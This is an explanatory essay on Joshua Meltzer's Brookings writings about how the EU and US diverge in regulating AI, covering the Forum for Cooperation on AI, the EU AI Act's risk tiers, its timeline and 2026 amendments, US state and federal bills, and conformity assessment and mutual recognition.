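# Joshua Meltzer on US–EU divergence in AI regulation and the EU AI Act

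## Meltzer, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, and the two systems of regulation

Joshua Meltzer is a scholar of trade and technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, D.C. Between 2021 and 2023 he wrote, often with colleagues, about the effects of the European Union and the United States regulating artificial intelligence (AI) differently. The EU was then drafting the AI Act, a single law covering AI in nearly every field. The United States had no such law and left AI mostly to the agencies and statutes that already governed medicine, credit and employment. Meltzer and his co-authors asked what the difference would cost companies that sell AI in both markets, and how far the two governments could make their rules compatible without passing the same law.

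Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to a technology across all sectors. Under the AI Act, for example, the same chapter governs software that sorts job applications and software that marks exams. Sectoral regulation gives each field its own rules and regulator. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration reviews an AI tool that reads X-rays, while financial regulators oversee one that scores loan applicants. Fragmentation occurs when incompatible rules split a market, for example if a maker of hiring software had to run one bias test for New York and a different one for Paris. Interoperability is the ability of different legal regimes to work together. If the French authorities accepted the New York test, the two regimes would be interoperable on that point, even though their laws still differed.

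Before he worked on AI, Meltzer negotiated trade agreements for Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and served as a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Washington. He then joined Brookings, where he has worked on the overlap between digital technology and international trade and investment. He was an expert witness in the Schrems II litigation, in which the EU's top court struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the US, so he had direct experience of how a difference between European and American law can interrupt commerce. Melbourne Law School's profile *Dr Joshua Meltzer*, which lists his teaching for 2026, still lists his main post as senior fellow at Brookings.

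### The Forum

Much of this work came out of the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, founded in 2019. The forum began as a dialogue among Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, according to CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report "Strengthening international cooperation on AI"* (2021), and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. It uses a format diplomats call "track 1.5", in which senior officials hold non-binding talks with experts from industry, universities and civil society. China is not a member, although CEPS listed "ways forward with China" among the topics for later meetings.

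The Forum held nine dialogues in the sixteen months from June 2020. In October 2021 it published its first report, by Cameron Kerry, Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Rosanna Fanni, with 15 recommendations on regulation, standards and joint research. The AI Act was then a draft, and EU officials were taking part in the dialogues, which gave Meltzer and his co-authors an unusual chance to raise objections with them directly.

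The Forum still meets, but the comparison of European and American rules, which had occupied Meltzer, is now one of many topics. In October 2022 the participants discussed how the AI Act would have companies check their products, and in May 2023 they turned to generative AI. Brookings lists a dialogue on the energy and water use of data centres in November 2025. The twenty-ninth dialogue, on 31 March 2026, dealt with the uneven spread of AI across firms and countries.

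The Forum's leadership has also changed. Meltzer used to lead it with Kerry, a former acting US secretary of commerce, while Renda led it for CEPS. Brookings now lists Kerry, Renda and Elham Tabassi as the leaders, though Meltzer's Melbourne profile still describes him as co-leader. Tabassi earlier led the writing of the US government's main guidance on AI risk.

Technology companies help fund both institutes, through donations to Brookings and corporate membership fees to CEPS. Brookings maintains that donors do not influence its scholars' findings, and Meltzer (2022), in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua P. Meltzer*, told a US Senate subcommittee on trade that the views were his own and not those of Brookings or its trustees. Still, large technology companies stand to save a good deal if one set of tests satisfies several governments. Their funding does not mean the arguments are wrong, but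 it is a reason to check whether those arguments give as much weight to the people the rules protect as to the firms that must follow them.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then changed it considerably, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act is risk-based, meaning that the requirements for an AI system are stricter the more harm it could do. The Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk.

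At the top, the Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect only on 2 December 2026.

High-risk AI systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who may have a loan. A system is also generally high-risk if it acts as a safety component in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, for example in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, make human oversight possible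 and, before selling the system, complete a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

The next level down carries transparency duties. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act adds almost no requirements for the remaining systems, which the Commission says make up most AI.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit these risk categories because nobody can predict what people will use them for. Parliament and the Council therefore added a separate chapter that sorts models by capability. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act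 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI as examples.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reported. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve.

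The Act can apply to American companies even if they are based entirely in the United States. Under *Article 2*, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it applies to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also applies to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. The Act therefore covers an Ohio firm that ranks job applicants for a client in Munich, even if the software stays in Ohio. The same article exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and those that serve only scientific research. Open-source systems are partly exempt.

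The duties arrive in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban; machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
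| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that Meltzer and his colleagues wrote about most, do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its preamble, the legislators blamed delays in writing the technical standards that companies need and in setting up national authorities. They argued that holding firms to the old date would have raised costs without good reason.

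The practical delay is longer than the dates in the table suggest. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design, and one lawful sale also exempts later units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Private companies have no such deadline, so a hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

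The omnibus also moved one industry, machinery, away from the horizontal model. AI in machinery will be regulated mainly under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. The legislators themselves called this a "sectoral approach". For other products, the Commission is to specify by August 2027 where existing safety law already protects people well enough that particular AI Act duties need not apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and said that the EU had only given itself more time. That is fair for Annex III, where the list of high-risk uses is unchanged and only the date has moved, but it understates the change for machinery makers, who will have to follow different rules.

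### American law

The US has no federal statute equivalent to the AI Act, and agencies apply older laws to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about what its AI does, and employers must comply with the law against discrimination in hiring whether a manager or a program rejects an applicant. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of their systems.

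Since January 2025 the White House has pushed for less regulation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025 to remove policies that the administration regarded as barriers to innovation. The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In 2025 state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

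Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the administration's large budget bill. Trump responded in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which threatens to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. According to the GW Center, Colorado, Utah and Texas rolled back or narrowed legislation as a result, but California, New York and Illinois did not.

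Those three states now have laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) with similar scope and definitions. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices. New York's RAISE Act also requires them to report incidents and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other state requires. The GW Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, much as global companies extended the EU's data protection rules to all their customers.

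Members of Congress have begun to borrow from state AI laws while trying to override them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft "Great American AI Act" in the House. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording appears to leave alone state laws about particular uses of AI, such as hiring. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five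 bills to watch*, reported that dozens of AI bills were before Congress.

The GW Center sees the two systems converging. It argues that both the House draft and the AI Act follow the pattern of product-safety law. They define the product and who is responsible for it, require checks before it reaches the market, and require serious incidents to be reported to a public authority. The GW Center calls the American draft stricter because outside auditors would assess the models, whereas a European manufacturer may declare its own product compliant.

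The comparison is useful, but it matches rules that cover different things. Self-declaration is part of the EU's regime for high-risk systems, though some products and biometric systems in that regime can need an outside assessor. The House draft deals with frontier models, which the EU covers in its chapter on general-purpose AI, through risk assessments and the AI Office. The EU, California and Illinois do have similar rules for frontier models, but the similarity does not extend to ordinary uses of AI, where most companies will encounter the law. From December 2027, the seller of a new CV-sorting program will need a conformity assessment in the EU, while in the US it will still be subject to employment law and whatever each customer's state has enacted.

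## The 2021 report: shared principles, different ways of judging risk

When the Forum's first report appeared, most of the rules it compared were still drafts or guidance. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, drew on eight round tables, interviews with participants and a comparison of the seven governments' policy documents. They did not survey companies or follow a product through two sets of rules. The report is therefore a good guide to what officials and experts thought governments could agree on in 2021, but it offers little evidence of how the rules would affect a particular firm or job applicant.

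Kerry and colleagues found little disagreement among governments on general principles. The report reprints a table by BSA, a trade association of software companies, which checks ten principles, such as fairness and explainability, against documents from the EU, Australia, Japan, Singapore and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Forty of the fifty boxes have a full tick. The United States has no column, though it has joined the OECD's principles. Kerry and colleagues expected disagreements to start when governments turned the principles into rules.

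### Six questions about risk

Most governments in the Forum favoured a risk-based approach, but that term leaves much unspecified. Kerry and colleagues divided the idea into six questions to see how far the governments agreed.

The 2021 report first considers which risks should count. It includes risks to safety and fundamental rights, along with harms that no single product causes, including damage to the democratic process and the collapse of critical infrastructure. It also raises concerns about algorithms that affect one another. For example, two trading programs might each pass every test alone but cause a crash together, and a regulator who checks one product at a time would miss that risk.

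The next issue was how to weigh benefits, which depends heavily on what AI is compared with. A program that misses 5 percent of tumours would look dangerous compared with a perfect test, but valuable compared with a doctor who misses 10 percent. Kerry and colleagues thought that failing to use a safe, well-established system might sometimes be irresponsible, so a government also has to decide whether to count the harm of going without AI.

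The third question was how to sort systems into classes. In 2020 the Commission had planned two, high-risk and everything else. Its 2021 draft had four, which brought it closer to the five that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended. Meanwhile, NIST was working on a framework that organisations could adapt to their own size and sector. Kerry and colleagues suggested a shared matrix of how each country classified each application, so that developers could look up what to expect in each market even if governments never agreed on the classes.

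Some uses of AI may be too dangerous to allow even with safeguards. The Commission's draft proposed to ban social scoring by governments, some remote biometric identification in public places, and systems that manipulate people's behaviour, such as a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. Kerry and colleagues saw room for common bans or moratoriums but found the wording on manipulation too loose, since many ordinary consumer apps influence behaviour to some degree.

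The fifth question was who should assess a system. Its developer knows how the algorithm works, while the organisation using it knows the setting and can arrange human oversight. An outside assessor may know less about the algorithm and the setting but has less reason to overlook a fault.

Finally, governments had to decide what happens after deployment, because a system that keeps learning can become unsafe after passing its first test. Kerry and colleagues therefore wanted repeated assessments, monitoring, ways for people to seek redress, and the power to update a system remotely or withdraw it.

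### Four tiers and a cost-benefit test

The EU and the US differed most over how to weigh benefits and how to classify systems. The Commission based its four risk tiers on threats to safety and fundamental rights, and a provider could not avoid a tier's obligations by showing that its system had large benefits.

The American test came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. In guidance issued in November 2020, OMB told agencies that they need not reduce every foreseeable risk. As Kerry and colleagues quote the guidance, agencies should look for unacceptable harm, or harm with "expected costs greater than expected benefits". An expected cost is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a system does $2,000 of damage to one user in a thousand, the expected cost is $2 per user, so the system passes if the average user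 gains $5. OMB also favoured leaving a risk to existing law if the costs of a new rule would exceed its benefits.

The test has an advantage in that it can count the people a useful system would help. But it requires estimates that nobody had for many new uses of AI, and it can let small gains for many people outweigh a serious wrong to a few. The OMB did ask agencies to consider fairness and who bears the costs, which partly addresses the second objection. Under the Commission's approach, an employer's savings do not weaken an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination. But the Commission's list is blunt, because it imposes the same duties on a trivial hiring program as on a powerful one.

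The American approach in this comparison was largely not implemented. White House guidance had required agencies to draw up plans for regulating AI. In Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (2023), Alex Engler, who co-wrote the 2021 report, cites a Stanford count that only five of 41 major agencies had done so by December 2022. Only the health department's plan was thorough. Kerry and colleagues had warned that the American approach was still changing, but they treated the guidance as the working counterpart to the AI Act that it never became.

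They also rejected a common explanation for the difference, that the EU is always more precautionary than the US, which they said has "scant support in the empirical evidence". Their source is *The Reality of Precaution*, a 2010 book by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues on risk regulation in general. The book gives fair reason to doubt that Europeans are by temperament more cautious than Americans, but it cannot show which side is more cautious about AI, since it appeared a decade before either had rules for it.

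### One hiring tool under both systems

The report's discussion of risk has no extended example, but one of Engler's can illustrate it. A European developer adapts a large language model, offered over the internet by an American company, to analyse applicants' cover letters. Suppose the developer sells the tool to employers in Lyon and Chicago.

Officials in both places would worry that the tool might mark down applicants because of their sex, race or disability. In Lyon, the tool counts as high-risk because hiring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Before the first sale, the developer must document the tool, provide for human oversight, meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination, and enter the tool in a public EU database. These requirements apply whether or not the tool saves employers time.

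In Chicago, the developer needs no federal approval. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work. According to Engler, it could require some transparency and an alternative to AI for disabled applicants, and act against a tool that discriminates. To go further under the OMB's guidance, an agency would first have to compare the harm to wrongly rejected applicants with the benefits of faster hiring. It might also ask whether human recruiters do any better.

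If the tool ranked cover letters almost at random, it would treat men and women, or black and white applicants, equally badly. The EU would forbid its sale because it would fail the accuracy requirement. The US would still allow it to be sold, because on those facts it would not break the law against discrimination, and the EEOC has no general power to demand accuracy. Both governments can call their approach risk-based and agree about the danger of bias, but still differ on whether this tool may be sold.

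In Engler's example, the developer is responsible for the finished tool in the EU, but it can access the underlying model only remotely and may be unable to show that the model is robust or explain its output. The American company that built the model has the information but operates under a different legal system.

### What divergence costs

Kerry and colleagues argue that such differences cost money. A developer may have to build a separate version of its model for each market. It may also have to collect and store data differently in each place, which complicates its systems and makes the data less useful for other projects. Small firms suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to spread over several sets of rules. The same is true of companies that make one component of a larger product. The report gives the example of a product that combines a language model from Canada,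 video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France. If each component has to meet different rules in every market, fewer specialised firms can afford to take part.

The mechanisms are plausible, but Kerry and colleagues do not measure them. They are less confident in the executive summary, where different rules "may necessitate" different models, than in the main text, where the rules "will require" them. Their only figure for the cost of divergence, $780 billion a year, is for the financial industry. It comes from a survey by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, a business group, though they credit it to the OECD itself. According to IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018), the respondents were more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at large financial institutions. These people know the costs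 well but also have an interest in simpler rules, and their answers cannot be used to estimate what a second version of a hiring tool would cost.

The evidence on small firms is not much better. Kerry and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have hurt the advertising revenue of Google and Facebook less than that of smaller companies. But the GDPR is a single law, so its effects suggest that strict rules burden small firms more, which would remain true if every country adopted the same rules. The survey of financial institutions is more relevant because it found that divergence cost smaller firms more, though only in finance.

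Engler gives two reasons to expect lower costs. A company can often choose between keeping two versions of its product and applying the EU's rules everywhere, so divergence costs it no more than the cheaper option unless the rules conflict outright. Engler also observed that companies already adapted many AI models for hiring or lending to particular countries and languages. A firm that needs a French version anyway loses less when French rules differ. This second reason has probably weakened since 2023, because one general-purpose model can now read cover letters in many languages.

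Kerry and colleagues also argued that common rules would protect the public, as well as reduce companies' costs. If rules differ, developers can move to the most lenient country, and governments may relax their standards to compete for investment. Common rules only protect the public if they are strict enough, however, and the report covers how to make rules compatible in much more detail than how strict they should be.

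### The case for acting early

Kerry and colleagues wanted governments to start aligning their AI policies soon, before the rules became law. They argued that this would be easier because AI policy was young everywhere and depended less on existing legal traditions than other fields did. Drafts are easier to change than statutes, but the point about legal traditions was doubtful even in 2021, because those traditions had shaped EU and US policy from the beginning. The AI Act grew out of the EU's product-safety law, as they acknowledge, and most American agencies could only apply older statutes to AI.

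They wrote that cooperation "should not be interpreted as complete global harmonization", because countries legitimately differ in their priorities, legal traditions and economies. They also saw some value in these differences, since governments can learn from one another's experiments. The report borrows an OECD list of eleven forms of regulatory cooperation, from exchanging information to creating supranational institutions. The Forum itself is at the lightest end of that range. Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*, a short introduction to the report, describes the same strategy of starting with light forms of cooperation and building up to more substantial ones over time.

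Five of the fifteen recommendations concern risk and regulation most directly. Under the first, R1, governments would commit to consulting one another before adopting AI policies. Canada had already written international cooperation into its guidance on assessing new regulations. Governments could make such commitments quickly, but they could still ignore their partners' views after consulting them.

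R4 calls for agreement on the outline of a risk-based approach: which risks to consider, whether to classify them, and what assessment each level requires. Kerry and colleagues thought general agreement could come soon but a shared classification would take longer. As the hiring tool shows, general agreement changes little without a shared classification.

R5 proposes common "redlines", or uses of AI that all the governments would forbid. The list would start short, with uses such as generalised social scoring by governments, and grow as the governments agreed on more. Social scoring was a sensible place to start but an easy one, because democracies give up little when they renounce a practice they associate with China. Agreement on police use of facial recognition would have been harder, since some of them want it. Engler later remarked that a ban on government scoring might mainly signal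 opposition to authoritarian uses of AI, while a ban that also covered companies could have more effect.

Under R6, regulators in the same field would work together, starting with health care, transport and finance, where detailed rules already exist. Kerry and colleagues thought that people exaggerated the contrast between horizontal and sectoral regulation, because the AI Act would have to fit in with the EU's rules for particular sectors and the OMB's guidance gave American agencies some common direction. The EU's 2026 decision to regulate AI in machinery mainly through machinery law supports the first point, but the shortage of agency plans counts against the second. Sectoral cooperation also faces obstacles, even in a mature field such as medical devices, where the report shows three risk classes in the US and four each in Japan and the EU, with different rules on who approves what.

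R7 would create a joint platform for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision. Governments would share the results, and a developer might eventually be able to complete a sandbox in one country and use the outcome in the others. Kerry and colleagues considered the platform useful even if governments never agreed on how to judge risk. Governments could share results without that agreement, but accepting each other's results would be harder. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sandbox could suspend certain requirements for up to two years, whereas the EU's draft used sandboxes to test whether a system complied before deployment. A company's success in the US sandbox with some requirements suspended would therefore have given a European regulator little evidence that its system complied with EU rules.

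### Have the two systems converged?

Two years later, Engler tested the hopes set out in the report and found mixed results. He found "near perfect overlap" between the principles in the AI Act and those in two American documents, the NIST framework and the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but far more divergence than convergence in the actual rules. His comparison covers eight kinds of AI application, and he lists no American policy for four of them, including chatbots and social media feeds. Prospects for convergence were best for physical products, because many American manufacturers already meet the EU's stricter safety rules, and worst for online platforms and for decisions about jobs, education and credit.

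Engler attributed much of the gap to legal powers. No American agency had the authority to enforce all the principles that the White House had endorsed. This is a serious problem for R4, because discussing risk with a European counterpart does not allow an agency to impose requirements that Congress has not authorised. Engler advised the EU to let regulators adapt the AI Act's requirements to particular applications, which would make them easier to match with American sectoral rules.

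General-purpose models exposed a different weakness in the six questions of 2021, which, like the Commission's draft, work best if a regulator knows what a system is for. Both governments responded by using the amount of computation used in training to decide which models needed the most attention. In spring 2024, an official of the EU's AI Office and a co-author compared the two approaches in Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*. The AI Act presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its initial reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, which no model known at the time had reached.

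Both texts dealt with documentation, model evaluation and cybersecurity, but they addressed different risks. The executive order concentrated on security threats, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, while the AI Act's concept of systemic risk also included large-scale discrimination and harm to human rights. The Act bound every provider on the EU market, whereas the order mostly instructed federal agencies and required companies only to report. The Brookings comparison warned that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen", and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The similarity that the GW Regulatory Studies Center found in 2026 therefore comes from state laws and a draft bill in Congress, and has little to do with the federal policy that the Forum had studied.

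Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, disagree that the systems have converged. They argue that the EU tries to anticipate risks with a comprehensive set of rules, which makes the rules hard to adapt later, while American lawmakers act when a specific risk is clearly present, or one sector at a time. Reversing the usual ranking, they judge the American approach "more stringent in practice" because it is easier to enforce. They also think that US states learn from one another's laws in a way the EU's design makes difficult.

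Harcourt and colleagues disagree with Engler partly because they give state laws a central place, while Engler left them out. Their conclusion also fits the 2021 report's doubts about European precaution, since a long list of duties protects nobody if regulators cannot enforce it. It is early to draw that conclusion about hiring, though. American agencies and courts can already act against a biased tool, but the EU's duties for such tools do not begin until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well European regulators will enforce them.

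## The 2022 assessments: definition, enforcement and standards in the draft AI Act

In 2022 Meltzer moved from comparing seven governments' policies to examining a single bill, the draft AI Act. He wrote two short pieces about it with Aaron Tielemans, a research assistant at Brookings. *The European Union AI Act* (Meltzer and Tielemans, 2022), a brief from May, goes through the points that the Parliament and the Council had yet to settle and discusses how each would affect cooperation with other countries. *The EU AI Act* (Meltzer and Tielemans, 2022), from September, condenses the brief for the online magazine Encompass and adds the dispute over general-purpose AI. It misdates the Commission's April 2021 proposal to April 2022.

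Both pieces describe the debate more than they take sides. Meltzer and Tielemans were mainly concerned that the EU would settle these points without considering the effects abroad, and they saw a "window" for other governments to influence the text. The final Act resolved most of the disputes.

### What counts as AI

The Commission's draft defined AI as software that is built with a technique on an annexed list and generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people have set. The list included machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, but also logic-based methods and ordinary statistics. The part about outputs followed the OECD's definition.

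Meltzer and Tielemans warned that a narrow definition of AI would leave some harmful systems outside the law, while a broad one would cover common software that harms nobody. The Council first proposed to cover only machine learning and later added knowledge-based approaches. Parliament's lead committees preferred the Commission's broad version. Meltzer and Tielemans expected whichever definition the EU adopted to become a reference point for other countries, because no government had yet defined AI for regulatory purposes.

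The final Act dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For example, the Act doesn't cover a program that applies an employer's rule to reject every applicant without a driving licence, but it does cover one that learned from past hiring decisions whom to reject. The Commission's draft might have covered both programs.

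The OECD's definition of AI helped governments converge, as Meltzer and Tielemans had hoped, though the EU mostly followed the OECD. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU's negotiators agreed on nearly the same wording a few weeks later. NIST's risk framework adapts an earlier OECD version. The EU and the US therefore roughly agree on what AI is, which is useful but doesn't settle what the law should require of it.

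### General-purpose AI

By September 2022 lawmakers were also arguing about whether the Act should cover AI with no fixed purpose. Supporters said developers were in the best position to guard against misuse. Opponents replied that developers could not foresee every use and should not answer for all of them. Meltzer and Tielemans reported both arguments without choosing between them. After ChatGPT appeared two months later, leaving such AI out of the Act became much harder to defend.

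The chapter on general-purpose models partly addresses the opponents' objection, because duties such as documentation do not require a developer to predict every use. It does not fully help the developer in Engler's hiring example, who builds on another company's model and may be unable to explain its output. Article 25 addresses that problem by requiring a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide (version amended in July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

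The same article covers cases where another company turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not make such a change. A chatbot company could therefore avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms of use, but a company that supplies a model under a written agreement could not rely on that exception.

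### Uneven enforcement

The draft left most enforcement to national authorities, with a European board to coordinate them. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, feared that some countries would lack the staff or the will to enforce it. The EU had already had this problem with its data protection law. Critics had accused Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large American technology companies, of holding up cases.

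Meltzer and Tielemans were also concerned that weak enforcement in one member state could hurt exporters in another. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each party accepts conformity assessments carried out in the other's territory. If European countries applied the Act with different degrees of care, the US would have less reason to trust a certificate from any of them.

The EU has since centralised part of this supervision. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments refined its powers over AI systems built on them. It is now responsible for such a system if the same company or corporate group made both it and the model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, particularly those with their own sectoral regulators.

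The AI Office would normally supervise a hiring tool that a large AI company sold and based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise Engler's developer, who uses someone else's model. Tudorache's concern therefore still applies to many smaller providers. Slow progress in setting up national authorities was one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules.

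### Who checks a high-risk system

Meltzer and Tielemans also examined conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The developer of a CV-sorting tool does this check itself, and no outsider has to examine the tool. The developer sets up a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products). It then compiles technical documentation, checks the tool against each legal requirement and confirms that it built the tool as documented. It signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. Regulators can ask for the documents after the tool goes on sale.

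Other systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It examines the documentation, audits the quality management system and issues a certificate if the product passes. It can also return for periodic audits.

Parliament's two lead members disagreed about how widely to allow self-assessment. Brando Benifei doubted that it would protect consumers and fundamental rights, while Tudorache worried about burdening companies. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wanted outside checks for every high-risk system. Meltzer and Tielemans thought self-assessment could lead to "divergent approaches and outcomes", including disagreements over whether a system was high-risk at all. The final Act still kept self-assessment for most uses in Annex III.

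| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment under Article 43 |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies, often a notified body |

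Even in the last group, outside assessment is not always required. A manufacturer may still assess its own product if the product's safety law allows this after the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. It must also have applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, described the system less accurately than he and Tielemans had a year earlier. He wrote that the Act requires assessments of high-risk systems "by third parties", with no exception for self-assessment. That was wrong for most Annex III systems, which providers could assess themselves under the draft and still can under the final Act. The error matters because he proposed mutual recognition agreements to stop these assessments from becoming trade barriers. An American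 company that assesses its own hiring tool in the United States has no outside certificate to recognise. Such agreements would help much more with products like medical devices.

### An American medical device in Europe

Suppose a company in Minnesota makes software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for sale in the US, and the company wants to launch it in Germany after August 2028, when the high-risk rules for such products begin to apply.

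Without mutual recognition, the company would start with the EU's medical device law. Such diagnostic software generally needs a notified body, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The company would prepare its documentation and hire a notified body in, say, Munich. That body would use one procedure to check the device against both medical device law and the AI Act's requirements on training data, accuracy and human oversight. With the certificate, the company could apply the CE mark and sell the software throughout the EU.

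American clearance would not replace any of these steps. The company could reuse its clinical data, but the assessors in Munich would reach their own judgement and might ask for further tests. They would also need authorisation to check AI requirements. Bodies that already assess medical devices may do this if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 2026 amendments let them use a single application where medical device law provides for one, which should reduce the risk of a shortage of authorised assessors.

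If the EU and the US had a mutual recognition agreement covering AI medical devices, a testing body in Minneapolis could assess the software against EU law and issue a certificate that German authorities would accept. The company could deal with local assessors, and if the same body also worked on American approvals, it might run some tests once for both markets. Article 39 of the AI Act allows this by letting bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, provided they meet the same or equivalent requirements.

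The software would still have to comply with EU law. Meltzer proposed letting companies test a product at home against the importing country's rules, which removes duplicate assessors but leaves both sets of requirements in place. American clearance would be enough on its own only if the EU accepted that US law protects patients equally well, which is a much harder agreement to reach.

### Why international standards may not be enough

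Many of the Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no percentage for a hiring tool. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into procedures that engineers can follow. They are written mainly by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is listed, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

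Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then prove compliance without that presumption. Meltzer and Tielemans expected this to create a strong incentive to design AI around European standards. They wanted the EU to balance its own process against the need for global standards, since a company that can follow one standard everywhere avoids much of the cost of fragmentation.

Meltzer explained in 2023 why the existing international standards that the EU could have relied on might not be suitable. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, helps an organisation manage AI risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the people a system affects. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 disabled applicants and only one sues, winning €20,000. If fixing the tool would cost €50,000, an employer that considered only its own losses might not fix it. Under the Act, the harm to all 100 applicants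 counts, whether or not they sue.

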